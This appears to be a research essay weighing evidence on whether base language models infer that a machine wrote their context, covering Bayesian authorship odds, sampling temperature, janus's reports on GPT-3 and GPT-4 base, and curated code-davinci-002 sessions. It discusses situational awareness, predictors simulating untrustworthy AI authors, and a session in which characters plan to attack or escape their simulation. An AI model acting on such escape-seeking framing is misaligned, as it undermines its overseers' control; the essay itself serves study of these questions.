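# Evidence on whether base language models infer that a language model wrote their context

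## What a base model is and what it could infer about its context

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens from books, web pages and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or four more questions, because one question often follows another in the training text (Šekrst, 2026, *Who Put the I in AI?*).

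Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant, or chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on a small set of curated dialogues. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning tend to follow, pushing the model towards answers that raters prefer or a scoring program scores highly. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. Šekrst gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant.

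A chat model will usually say it is an AI when asked, because its developers trained it to. A base model isn't trained to describe itself, but as it generates, its context (the text it uses to predict the next token) fills up with its own writing, which may carry signs of where it came from. It is hard to test whether base models recognize those signs, partly because people mean several different things by recognizing them.

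### How a model comes to read its own output

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's predicted distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. After a few hundred rounds, the model has generated most of its context. Plain text doesn't mark which tokens came from a person and which came from the model.

Pretraining has no such loop. The next token in a training document is fixed regardless of what the model predicts. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) observe in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the model therefore never sees the consequences of its outputs.

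How the program draws the token also matters, and a setting called temperature controls this. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the program draws them at those rates at temperature 1, and at about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token.

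Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is, so low entropy means a confident prediction. It equals H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.90 nats, which falls to 0.59 at temperature 0.5.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* why this matters for safety. They propose getting useful work out of very capable predictors by having them predict what human researchers would write. The plan fails if the model infers that an AI wrote the text so far and predicts how that AI, which may be untrustworthy, would continue. It also fails, less dangerously, if the model infers that it is predicting itself, because then any output counts as a correct prediction.

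### Prediction as a guess about the author

Pretraining only trains a model to predict text, but inferring things about the author helps it do that. For example, a recipe with "colour" in its first line is more likely to use the word "aubergine" than "eggplant". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and Raghunathan, 2021) argues more generally that a model must infer a hidden property of the whole document to produce coherent next tokens. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) treats the context as narrowing down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author.

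A language model is one more possible author. Machine authorship, the hypothesis that some language model wrote the context, can therefore go into the same calculation as nationality or mood. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, write out the rule for an ideal judge who has to tell model text from human text. For machine authorship it reads:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum, over all tokens, of log [ P(token | machine) / P(token | human) ]

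The prior and posterior odds are the probability that a machine wrote the text divided by the probability that a person did, before and after reading it. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, the log of the token's probability if a machine is writing divided by its probability if a person is, given everything before it. In the three-token example, people pick the tokens at 60%, 30% and 10%, and a machine at temperature 0.5 picks them at 78%, 20% and 2%. The most common token then adds 0.27 nats in favour of the machine, and the rarest subtracts 1.5. Averaged over what the machine writes, the gain is about 0.09 nats per token. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and multiplying it by the number of tokens gives the expected evidence.

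Small differences per token add up quickly. If the prior probability of machine authorship is 1%, again with invented numbers, the log prior odds are −4.6. With 200 tokens of context and 0.01 nats of evidence per token, the text adds 2 nats, which raises the log odds to −2.6 and the probability of machine authorship to only about 7%. At 0.05 nats per token, the text adds 10 nats, which raises the log odds to +5.4 and the probability to 99.6%. Reaching even odds takes about 460 tokens at the lower rate and about 92 at the higher rate.

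The inference affects the next prediction. An ideal predictor mixes what a person would write next and what a machine would write next, weighting each by its posterior probability. When the probability of a machine author is 7%, the predicted continuation is still mostly what a person would write, and at 99.6% it is almost entirely what a machine would write.

There are reasons to expect that real networks don't follow the rule closely. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges extract only a fraction of the available evidence, so they divide the evidence by a "slowdown" factor. With a slowdown of 10, the stronger case above ends at about 3% instead of 99.6%. Models may also extract only part of the evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the same decomposition to model how chat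 models take on a persona, and had to let evidence grow less than proportionally with the number of examples. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports that base models also underuse the prior when a prompt states one.

The prior depends on what the model has learned about the world. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which would have suggested a very good human player in 1990 but almost certainly a computer in 2022.

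When a model samples text at temperature 1, the tokens are on average exactly as surprising as its own estimates predict. Any evidence that a model wrote the text must therefore be something the model can detect afterwards but could not avoid while writing, such as a character whose age changes between chapters. Hubinger and colleagues think detecting such evidence is often easier than avoiding it, and they give the example of the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but very hard to produce. This constraint mostly disappears below temperature 1, where the text is more predictable than the model's own estimates imply.

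### Four claims that often run together

The claim that a base model "realises" it is reading machine text may mean any of four things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the model encodes machine authorship, meaning that its internal activations differ systematically between machine text and human text. The model's output may not reflect this difference. Laubrock found that the activations of six open-weight base models separated the two kinds of text, but the models' answers did not. Encoding may also be less impressive than it sounds, because simple classifiers that count words separated the same texts well.

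Own-output recognition means that a model treats text it generated differently from text by other models or by people. A model could encode that a machine wrote a text without recognising its own output, much as a teacher can spot chatbot prose without knowing which chatbot produced it. A model could also show own-output recognition without encoding machine authorship. Its own text is mostly unsurprising to it, and if low surprise by itself makes its next predictions more confident, entropy will drop on that text, as it would on a memorised poem, even though the model doesn't represent an author.

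In some samples, a character says that it is simulated. A character is a speaker or narrator in the generated text and is distinct from the model, as Darth Vader (an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten) is distinct from whatever is writing his lines. In a story about a suspiciously tidy town, "none of this is real" is a likely line of dialogue, so a model can produce it without encoding anything about who wrote the story so far. A model might also encode machine authorship while its characters discuss the weather because the plot calls for it. Hubinger and colleagues consider a predictor that keeps its simulated people from noticing inconsistencies.

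Finally, a model may answer correctly when someone asks who is writing, but a correct answer is weak evidence for the rest. Astral Codex Ten argues that a model rewarded for answering that it is a machine learning model will give that answer, and would answer that it was Darth Vader just as readily under a different reward. A base model has had no such reward, but a question that mentions AI can supply the answer. A wrong answer is also weak evidence against the rest, because most interviews in the training data are with people, and a model that encodes machine authorship may still continue an interview as a person would. Talk of being in a simulation doesn't count as a correct answer either, since a character who says that aliens are running the simulation is wrong about the author.

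### Testing a model that does not follow instructions

When asked a question directly, a base model may continue the text without answering. Researchers have several ways around this, which provide evidence about different claims.

One method is to read log-probabilities without generating any text. Laubrock gives the model a text followed by a question in German about whether a human or an AI wrote it, and ends the prompt just before the answer. He then measures the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). He averages over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for the one listed first. He excludes from the statistical comparisons any case where the two words together get less than 30% of the probability, since the model is then mostly predicting something other than these two answers.

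The comparison can also run the other way, from author to text. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, places the same response after two headers, each describing a different assistant, and compares how probable the base model makes the response under each. Summing the differences over many responses gives the kind of evidence term used in the odds formula. Amram used the method to detect hidden intentions, not authorship, and it caught some that the post-trained model from the same family missed when asked directly. A researcher could apply it to authorship by using the headers "a person wrote this" and "a language model wrote this".

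Sampled continuations are closer to what people see when they use a base model. Using them as evidence requires many samples and a count of how many show the behaviour, because a single eerie paragraph may be the most striking of fifty. Choosing which continuations to keep is called curation, and it can make a rare output look typical.

Both methods depend on the frame, the form in which the question is put to the model. Šekrst used five: a bare question and answer, a story in which someone questions a chatbot, a quotation to attribute, a third-person report of what the model said, and a question preceded by the statement that the system has no inner life. Four of the five need no instruction-following, since finishing a story or an attribution is ordinary text prediction. But a frame also adds information. A story about a chatbot supplies a machine narrator, and in Šekrst's more recent base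 model most of the first-person AI talk appeared in that frame. An answer that stays the same when the frame changes is therefore much stronger evidence than one that appears in a single frame.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations rather than its output. They train it using texts whose authorship they know, then test it on texts it has not seen. Success shows that the activations contain information about authorship, but not that the model uses it, since the researchers supplied the labels and the classifier learned to tell the texts apart.

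Of these methods, asking the model directly is the easiest to misinterpret when it fails. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' stated judgements about language with the probabilities the models assigned to text and found the judgements less accurate, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

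### Situational awareness and the three views

None of the four claims amounts to situational awareness, a broader idea about what a model knows of its own circumstances and can do with that knowledge. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define a situationally aware model as one that knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. They call this last condition self-locating knowledge and illustrate it with an imaginary Brad Pitt who has amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, but doesn't take it because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt.

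A base model could meet the first condition just from the papers and code in its training data. Inferring machine authorship would not be enough to meet the last. A model might assign 99.6% probability to a language model having written a document, in the same way that it might infer a Victorian author, and never apply what it has learned about language models to itself. Berglund and colleagues judged that base models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, failed both of the later conditions. None of this concerns consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats situational awareness as a matter of degree that behavioural tests can measure, and warns against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical sense.

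There are three views on how much base models infer about who wrote their context. The first is that a capable enough base model notices that its context does not read like human writing, infers that a machine wrote it, and writes differently as a result. The second is that talk of simulations in base-model output repeats familiar stories about simulated worlds, and seems more remarkable than it is because people keep and share the strangest samples. The third is that a model learns that it is the writer only in post-training, which singles out one speaker in the dialogue and trains the model on that speaker's lines. These views are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. For example, base models could encode machine authorship even if their eeriest samples repeat science fiction.

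## The view that capable base models notice they are reading their own text

The best-known holder of this view is janus, a pseudonymous researcher who spent hundreds of hours writing with GPT-3 after OpenAI released it in 2020. janus also built Loom, a program that generates several continuations of a text, displays them as a branching tree and lets the user choose which to extend. janus makes the claim in two sentences of a 2023 post on a wider subject, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, writing that larger models "often become aware that they are a LLM generating text". janus attributes this to generated text drifting away from the training corpus until a model can tell the two apart.

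The post is mostly about the lack of feedback in pretraining, where a model's output never affects what it has to predict. janus thinks this probably makes alignment easier, because a predictor that ignores its effects has no reason to seek power as a means to other goals. But a model that recognised its own text would be predicting something that depends on its own prediction. According to janus, removing machine-written text from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because a model trained only on human writing could still drift and notice the drift. Adding more machine-written text might shape what the model expects of language models, but the model could still conclude that it differs from the ones it had read about.

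### Characters who suspect a fiction engine

The earliest reports concern stories by GPT-3. Scott Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (Astral Codex Ten, September 2022) describes how, with the right prompt, the characters gradually come to suspect that some sort of fiction engine is writing them, and sometimes guess fairly well what it is.

janus told Alexander that this happens most often after a mistake. GPT-3 might be writing a story set in the Victorian era when a character takes out a mobile phone. To predict what comes next, the model needs some account of why a person would write a Victorian story with phones in it, and a dream, a simulation or an odd piece of science fiction would all fit. So the characters start to discuss the inconsistencies in their world. Alexander finds each step predictable and the end result "pretty weird".

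On this account, the model wrongly treats the text as a strange story that a person wrote on purpose, and it brings up simulation because that fits the genre. The Victorian example doesn't require GPT-3 to have considered that a machine wrote the text.

Alexander's example that comes closest to a correct guess is a story that janus generated as an imitation chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction. Professor Quirrell explains a branch of magic that creates books containing many possible storylines, inhabited by spirits who are self-aware only on the page. A slide then begins to type itself. Harry guesses that writing on the magical pages creates a "huge probability wave", and that a universe comes into being as he reads. His guess is a decent description of sampling from a language model. But janus picked the story as a favourite from a long session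 in Loom, Alexander quoted the best parts of it, and he calls it a "rigged demo".

GPT-3 sometimes correctly identified its own output as a language model's for a more mundane reason. Language models of that period often got stuck repeating a sentence, and many of the web pages in GPT-3's training data that repeated a sentence endlessly were showing its predecessor GPT-2 doing this. So GPT-3 would occasionally fall into a loop and then end it by remarking that the text was an example of a language model's output. In one case, janus was trying to generate documentation for Loom, and the text broke down into a column of "and"s, followed by the announcement of an essay on how to use GPT-2.

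This is better evidence than the Harry Potter chapter that a model inferred machine authorship. The loop is a real sign of a machine author, the model had learned this from its training data, and its continuation changed accordingly. But the prompt was already about an AI that writes text, so GPT-2 was a likely topic before the loop began. Alexander doesn't report how often loops end this way.

### Reports on GPT-4 base

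OpenAI gave a few researchers access to GPT-4's base model, usually called GPT-4 base. In November 2023, janus published informal notes on it, drawn mostly from Discord messages. Janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any output, so the notes describe the model's text without quoting it.

In the first long session, janus generated four 100-token continuations at a time and chose among them. janus saw only allusions to self-awareness, and no passage in which the model addressed the reader as itself. janus was fairly sure that some branches would quickly have led to one, but thought that keeping the text on its planned subject had probably selected against those branches.

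janus reports that in Loom sessions generally, the text tends to start describing itself and Loom, although nobody has introduced either idea except by choosing branches. This usually happened quickly, and faster with GPT-4 base than with earlier models. janus wasn't trying to produce it, but concedes that a preference for interesting and consistent text often favors it.

Several times, after producing something slightly garbled, GPT-4 base also generated text scolding the user for letting it write such gibberish. It then produced an end-of-text token, which separates documents in the training data and stops generation. It also generated what janus calls "ominous warnings", often alongside explicit talk of being a language model. These included warnings to janus that the technology was cursed and understood itself, that building the interface would end the world, or that the text was an empty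 nightmare that would turn its reader into one as well.

janus didn't think the self-awareness was new, but earlier base models had been much more tolerant of flaws. Another user compared GPT-4 base with code-davinci-002, the base model behind GPT-3.5. The older model glossed over contradictions, whoever had introduced them, and folded them into a more surreal story when they became too obvious. GPT-4 base needed the story itself to explain a defect, and otherwise it stopped continuing the text normally. It was also harder to steer. With earlier models janus could reach almost any outcome by choosing branches, whereas GPT-4 base tended to settle on an interpretation of the prompt and keep to it.

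More capable base models may notice their own text because they infer more from each clue. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus reports that GPT-4 base could often name the author of a forum comment from its text, and the same ability would help it detect signs of a machine author sooner. However, janus also found that GPT-4 base usually dated texts to 2020 or 2021 and took anything janus had contributed to, even a chat log, for a post on the forum LessWrong. Its usual guess was therefore an ordinary web document written by a person.

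The scolding also has a simpler explanation. Garbled text on the web often attracts a complaint, and the complaint is often the last thing on the page, so a good predictor might produce a complaint and then the end-of-text token without inferring anything about who wrote the garbled text. The wording would count against this explanation, because janus describes the model as objecting to having been allowed to *generate* the gibberish, which a forum commenter wouldn't say. But without the transcripts, it's impossible to know how much of that wording is janus's paraphrase.

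These reports also seem to conflict with the Victorian phone example. If errors reveal that a model wrote the text, self-description should appear sooner in flawed text, but janus reports that it appears sooner in coherent text. Both could be true if GPT-4 base needs a coherent context to reason well about anything, including who wrote it. The self-description could also come from the choice of branches and have little to do with errors.

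janus went on to speculate about Bing, the Microsoft chatbot built on GPT-4 that behaved erratically in early 2023. Perhaps, janus suggested, models in a certain range of ability perceive too much to believe in their own fictions and too little to understand their situation, and a bad round of further training made this worse. That is a guess about a model whose training Microsoft did not describe in detail, and it adds no evidence about base models.

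### Why an error can point to a machine

The mechanism behind these reports is the odds calculation from the previous section, applied to a rare and striking clue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mobile phone appears in 0.1% of Victorian stories written by people, by mistake or on purpose, and in 20% of those written by a language model. A phone is then 200 times as likely in a model's story as in a person's, which is 5.3 nats of evidence that a model wrote the text. That equals the evidence from 530 tokens of ordinary text at 0.01 nats each, and it raises the probability that a model is the author from 1% to 67%.

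How much the phone affects a real model depends on what the model has learned about machine-written text. GPT-3's characters concluded that they were in dreams or simulations, which a human author might have intended. A model that has read a lot about the failings of language models could also explain the phone as a language model's mistake.

A model that can spot the phone may still write it, because recognizing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. As in the previous section's factoring example, a model asked to continue "The prime factors of 82357328 are" will probably write something wrong that it could then see was wrong.

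Ordinary prose has the same problem in milder forms, because people don't write in the order others read. A scientist usually writes the abstract last, but it comes first in the paper. A base model has to write in reading order, so it states a finding before it has written any results, and by the results section it may be able to tell that they don't support the abstract. The same can happen in an essay that opens with its conclusion. A careful human author would go back and change the opening, but the sampling program only adds tokens to the end, so the mismatch stays in the context.

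Users of base models report a more gradual version of this. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 guide to working with these models, says that human prompts and machine continuations differ in tone, increasingly so as the text gets longer. The guide describes this as a build-up of error or "weirdness". It does little harm in fiction, where an odd turn may look like the author's choice. In a scientific paper, one false claim makes it much more likely that the paper is a bad one, and the model then continues it as a bad paper. A decline in quality is therefore not by itself a sign that the model has inferred that a machine wrote the text, since it may be responding to its own mistakes by imitating a worse human author.

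A base model that suspects a machine wrote its context can only imitate the machine-written text in its training data, which includes samples people shared because the AI seemed to be talking about itself. The suspicion could therefore lead a model to sound self-aware even if it knows nothing about its own situation. *Implications of predicting the next token* goes further and argues that each addition of model-written text to the training corpus strengthens the incentive for a model to represent itself as a text generator, because this helps it predict that text.

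One reader of janus's post objected that pretraining penalises a model for writing that its text comes from a language model, unless such statements occur in the corpus. Such statements do occur there, as GPT-3's loops show. Pretraining also never scores a model on its own output, so it can't directly penalise what a model writes after a thousand tokens of its own text. The objection does support a low prior that a language model wrote the context, because nearly all documents in a corpus of that period had human authors.

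### Why a calibrated model should not drift

Another reader, in the comments on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, asked whether the effect appears when sampling at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens. The question matters because, under fairly natural assumptions, the probability a model assigns to its context being model-written should not rise on average at that setting.

The main assumption is that the model behaves as a mixture of possible authors. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to janus's collected essays, describes base models in this way, as simulating a weighted combination of the processes that might have produced the context. Let π be the probability the model gives to machine authorship at the end of the prompt, and let x be a possible continuation. The model then gives x the probability P(x) = π P(x | machine) + (1 − π) P(x | human). What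 follows is an elementary derivation of the expected posterior when the program draws x from that same distribution:

expected posterior = Σ P(x) · P(machine | x)

= Σ P(x) · π P(x | machine) / P(x)

= π Σ P(x | machine) = π

The sums run over all possible continuations of a given length. The second line is Bayes' rule. In the third, P(x) cancels and the remaining probabilities sum to one. So the probability the model assigns to the text being machine-written equals its starting value on average, however long the text is and however good the model is at detecting machine-written text.

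A model sampling from a mixture can be thought of as picking an author at random and then writing as that author. With π at 1%, it writes as a person 99 times in 100, and the text then tends to look like a person's work. The previous section's example, in which 200 tokens raised a 1% prior to 99.6%, therefore doesn't apply here. It assumed that a machine had written the text in a machine's manner.

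The result is about an average, so the probability of a machine author can still change greatly in a single sample. In the Victorian example, the mixture produces a phone in about 0.3% of stories. The probability of a machine author rises from 1% to 67% in those stories and falls to 0.8% in the rest, which leaves the average at 1%. A calibrated model will therefore occasionally produce a text that makes it nearly certain the author is a machine, and such a text is no evidence of a general tendency.

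The posterior can reach 90% in only a limited share of samples because its average across all samples equals the prior, π. Those samples alone contribute at least 0.9 times their share to that average, so with a prior of 1%, no more than about 1.1% of samples can end at 90% or above.

### What has to fail for suspicion to grow

If suspicion rises on average, at least one of the derivation's assumptions must be false in that case. The false assumption could be about the sampling setting, the model's calibration, the absence of curation or the source of the prompt.

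The sampling setting is the easiest to check. *The Compleat Cybornaut* recommends temperatures from 0.5 to just above 1, so many Loom users have probably worked below the temperature at which the result holds. In the previous section's three-token example, text sampled at temperature 0.5 gave 0.09 nats of evidence per token that a machine wrote it. At that rate, a model that started with a 1% prior on machine authorship would reach even odds after about 50 tokens, provided it had learned what low-temperature text looks like. Cutting off unlikely tokens has a similar effect, because the text then lacks the rare words that people sometimes use.

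The derivation assumes that a model is calibrated, meaning that it writes slips exactly as often as its beliefs about authors imply. A real network may write them far more often, because it can't compute the right token in time, and then recognise them as errors a sentence later. Suppose the model in the Victorian example expects phones in 0.3% of its stories but actually produces them in 5%. The average posterior is then 0.05 × 67% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 4%, which is four times the prior. This is the version of janus's claim that would hold at temperature 1 with no human involved. It depends on how often a model makes errors that it can itself detect, which can be measured. Miscalibration can also have the opposite effect. A model whose idea of machine text comes from GPT-2's loops may treat its own fluent paragraphs as especially good evidence of a human author.

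Curated text no longer follows the model's distribution, since the person choosing a branch adds information with each choice, as *The Compleat Cybornaut* points out.

Finally, the derivation applies only to text the model generates. It doesn't cover the prompt or anything a person inserts later, because those words are not draws from the model's distribution, and they can raise or lower its suspicion. A well-written human prompt should lower it, and janus thought that one prompt worked well with GPT-4 base partly because a person had written it. A prompt about simulations or AI may raise it before the model has generated any text. For instance, in one of the code-davinci-002 sessions that Chakrabarti (2023) made public in *Situational awareness example*, the opening prompt already has a character announce that he is simulated.

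### How much of the evidence is public

In the comments under janus's 2023 post, Matt Goldenberg doubted the claim and asked for examples, saying he would be very surprised if models spontaneously wrote that they were language models without a prompt or a user steering them there. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali replied that he had seen the same thing as janus in a larger model whose outputs he wasn't allowed to share. He had first noticed it while curating outputs, without aiming for it, and expected it to replicate in an experiment that picked continuations at random. janus answered that many users of base models had seen the phenomenon and that trainees in a research programme were working on measuring it. A later commenter asked whether there was any update.

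Secrecy has been less of an obstacle since July 2024, when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, including its base model. Anyone with enough hardware can run it and publish the results. But most of the reports that circulate about such models don't address whether they suspect that a machine wrote their context. *Weird emergent properties on Llama 3 405B* includes a widely noticed exchange in which the model, asked who it is, writes that it looks around in confusion and doesn't know who or where it is. That model was Hermes 3 405B, which had already been fine-tuned, and not knowing who it is differs from suspecting a machine author.

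*What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant* uses a real base model, DeepSeek v3.1, and samples it properly, with 50 continuations at temperature 1 for each of three prompts. But each prompt opens by announcing a conversation between a human and a named AI assistant, so the model doesn't have to infer that one speaker is an AI.

There are therefore very few public transcripts. For GPT-3 there are the Harry Potter chapter and the Loom documentation, and only the Loom documentation names a language model. For code-davinci-002 there are Chakrabarti's sessions. janus's notes on GPT-4 base include no transcripts. For the Llama 3.1 405B base model, it is hard to find a public transcript in which the model comes to suspect a machine author without a prompt that suggests one. This scarcity is weak evidence against the view, since few people use base models and fewer publish the outputs.

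The claim is straightforward to test on an open base model. A researcher could give the model human-written openings that mention neither AI nor simulation, sample thousands of long continuations at temperature 1, keep all of them, and measure the probability the model assigns to machine authorship after the prompt and again at the end. If that probability starts at 1% and ends above 90% in clearly more than 1.1% of the samples, the model is detecting something in its own writing that it could not avoid producing.

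## The view that simulation talk comes from familiar stories and human selection

Until someone runs that test, a simpler explanation covers most of the public examples. People have written many stories about characters who discover that their world is unreal, and a base model imitates what people have written. The operator then reads many continuations and keeps the best ones. On this view, a character who announces that he lives in a simulation reflects the model's training data and the operator's choices, and his remark is almost no evidence about whether the model has inferred who wrote its context.

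### What the training text contains

Chakrabarti, who ran the code-davinci-002 sessions, lists some of this material in his notes, including *The Matrix*, Fassbinder's television series *World on a Wire* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, people like us are probably living in one. With so much of this in the training text, Chakrabarti doesn't find it very surprising that conversations between generated characters drift towards simulation.

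A small cue can make a model continue in a particular genre. *Implications of predicting the next token* gives the example of a player of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Whatever was happening in his story, he could "call for the chopper" and a Vietnam-era helicopter would come to rescue him. The model is always inferring what kind of document it is in, and that line is strong evidence of a war story. Similarly, a detail that doesn't belong in a scene suggests a story about dreams or false realities.

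The Victorian example from the previous section shows how this explanation competes with machine authorship. In that example, a mobile phone appeared in 0.1% of Victorian stories written by people. Suppose that three in ten of those were about dreams, time travel or simulation. If the model starts with a 1% prior on a machine author, then after the phone appears, the probability is 67% for a machine author and about 10% for a person writing a story of that kind. But 1% is probably far too high for a model trained in 2020, when there was little machine-written text to train on. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the probabilities are 0.2% and 30%. Such a model would often go on to write about dreams and simulations, and hardly ever about language models.

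If the model had inferred a machine author, we would expect its characters to mention prompts, training data or text prediction. If it had inferred a genre, they should instead mention subjects from the films and philosophy papers, such as captors, glitches and worlds inside worlds.

### The code-davinci-002 sessions

Chakrabarti held his sessions at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out safety research. He gave code-davinci-002 the opening of a dialogue, generated several continuations at each step and extended the ones he preferred. He called a character's discovery that it lives in a simulation "situational awareness". *The Compleat Cybornaut*, the guide that grew out of the same project, warns that the term usually refers to a model's knowledge about itself.

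The most reliable way to get the effect was simply to mention simulation or a film like *The Matrix* in the prompt. He could also get it fairly easily with characters from what he calls obscure fiction, using pairs from books by Vernor Vinge and Stanislaw Lem. These prompts may have worked because of what the fiction is about rather than its obscurity. The Lem pair, Trurl and Klapaucius, are robot inventors, and in one story Trurl builds a miniature kingdom of artificial subjects, so their names alone point to fiction about manufactured worlds.

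The most informative session opened with Vinge's characters Blueshell and Greenstalk discussing a lawsuit. All the beings who might have lived in the future are suing the people of the 2020s who designed an AI that wiped out life on Earth. The prompt doesn't mention simulation. A few turns later, Greenstalk objects that everyone is still here and alive. Blueshell answers that the AI wanted to control people more than to kill them, so it built a simulation of the human world and keeps them captive in it.

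The simulated world in this story explains how the characters can be plainly alive when the opening said that everyone was dead. That contradiction came from the human prompt and the story's own logic, so the model could resolve it without suspecting anything about its own writing.

In one branch, Blueshell then tells Greenstalk that they are in a story that the AI is writing at that moment. "The AI" is the one from the lawsuit, which has spent a million years travelling between the stars. Blueshell says it is building an Omega Point, the physicist Frank Tipler's term for a final state of the universe with unlimited computation. Blueshell's claim is close to the truth out of context, but nobody in the branch mentions a language model.

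The other published branch shares its text with the first up to the point where the simulation appears, so the two transcripts contain only one spontaneous occurrence. In the second branch, the characters soon lose interest in the simulation, move on to a profitable company called Turing & Co., and end up repeating variations on whether humans need money to be happy. Such repetition is a real sign of a machine author, but neither character remarks on it.

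Chakrabarti noticed that characters generally would say they were in a simulation and then drop the subject without more prompting or heavy pruning. He didn't think they were "committed" to the discovery, and they didn't act on it. He suggests that base models jump around too much, especially at high temperature.

To encourage them, Chakrabarti wrote a prompt in which Trurl and Klapaucius already know that they live in a simulation and want to make mischief. In one continuation they resolve to attack the simulation, in another they propose to work out how it runs and escape, and a third turns into physics-sounding nonsense that he suspects the model drew from Lem. He got more detailed plans only after passing the text to the post-trained chat version of GPT-4. This pattern fits the genre explanation, since a model can easily write a line of dialogue about living in a simulation, but would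 have to keep track of the discovery for pages to write a character who acts on it. The pattern is weak evidence against the explanation that the model infers machine authorship, though, because a model could infer who wrote the text and still lack the coherence to use that inference.

He writes that calling the sessions experiments "conveys an unreasonable confidence in their rigour or reproducibility", and he describes his observations as weak hunches that weren't conclusive enough to include in the main guide. His account of the lawsuit session also shows how he came to select for simulation. At first he extended whatever seemed interesting or well written, without looking for simulation. About six levels into the tree, it appeared in one or two branches, and from then on he tended to extend those.

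### What choosing branches adds

When an operator picks one of four continuations, any particular continuation becomes at most four times as likely to appear, because it has to be among the four to be picked. Each choice therefore supplies up to 2 bits of information. Over 20 choices, the operator can supply up to 40 bits, which makes a given text up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. The actual effect can be much smaller, since picking at random adds nothing and picking for good grammar may do little to favor text about simulation.

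An operator needs far fewer than a trillion samples to find simulation talk. Suppose that 2% of continuations mention simulation, which is an invented rate. In twenty rounds of four, the operator sees 80 continuations. If they are independent, the chance that at least one mentions simulation is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, it is 33%. If the operator then extends that branch, simulation is in the context, and the rate in later continuations will be much higher than 2%. The finished transcript may discuss simulation for pages because of one chance mention.

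This may be why Chakrabarti found the effect sometimes easy to get by accident but not always easy to produce on purpose. If it appears in 2% of continuations, someone who browses 80 of them will probably see it. Someone who writes a prompt to produce it, but doesn't raise the rate, has about a 10% chance of seeing it in five continuations.

Selection also raises the limit that the previous section derived for uncurated text, and eventually removes it. With a 1% prior on machine authorship, at most about 1.1% of a calibrated model's samples can end with the model 90% sure that a machine wrote them. If an operator picks the best of four samples once, the limit rises to 4.4%, and after three rounds it is 71%. After four rounds it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. A transcript from a 20-round session therefore can't show that a model became suspicious by itself.

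Two bits per round is often an underestimate. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests 5 to 10 continuations at each step near the start of a tree, which is 2.3 to 3.3 bits, and fewer than three continuations later on. janus worked with four continuations of 100 tokens each and often branched from the middle of one instead of the end. That gives 400 possible branching points, or up to 8.6 bits. Edits add more bits. *language ex machina*, an essay that code-davinci-002 produced in Loom, started from a single heading, and its curator then chose branches and made occasional small changes. Because the prompt was so short, nearly all of the curator's contribution came from those choices and changes.

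### The argument under Alexander's article

Readers raised the problem of human selection as soon as Astral Codex Ten published janus's Harry Potter chapter in 2022. One asked how many branches janus had gone through, because without that number they couldn't tell how impressed to be, and said scientists should likewise report every hypothesis they test. Another replied that janus usually reports bits of selection, counting 2 bits for each paragraph picked from four, although the count might leave out text that janus typed in.

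A third reader objected to the method of counting. If an operator reaches a good story after 4 bits of choices, searches hundreds of alternatives without finding a better one, and publishes the first, the official count is 4 bits. The reader argued that the true figure is more than 6, because the story was the best of hundreds. The reader compared this to testing 20 colours of jelly bean and reporting only the one that seems to cause cancer, which is just as dishonest if that colour was tested first. The same reader accepted that the 4-bit figure does show how readily GPT-3 would have produced that story. The second reader replied that the count already covers the whole process.

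I side with the objector on how often base models talk about simulation, because an estimate of that frequency should include the branches people rejected.

Other readers doubted that the passage showed what Alexander suggested. Harry's guess about how the magical pages work closely follows what Professor Quirrell has just told him, so GPT-3 may only have been rephrasing a description of itself.

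### Whether selection explains the rise

The best reply to this view is janus's report, in *impressions from base gpt 4*, that text starts to describe itself sooner with GPT-4 base than with earlier base models. Human selection can only amplify what a model produces. If janus used the same tool in the same way with each model, the amplification stayed constant, so the difference must have come from something other than selection.

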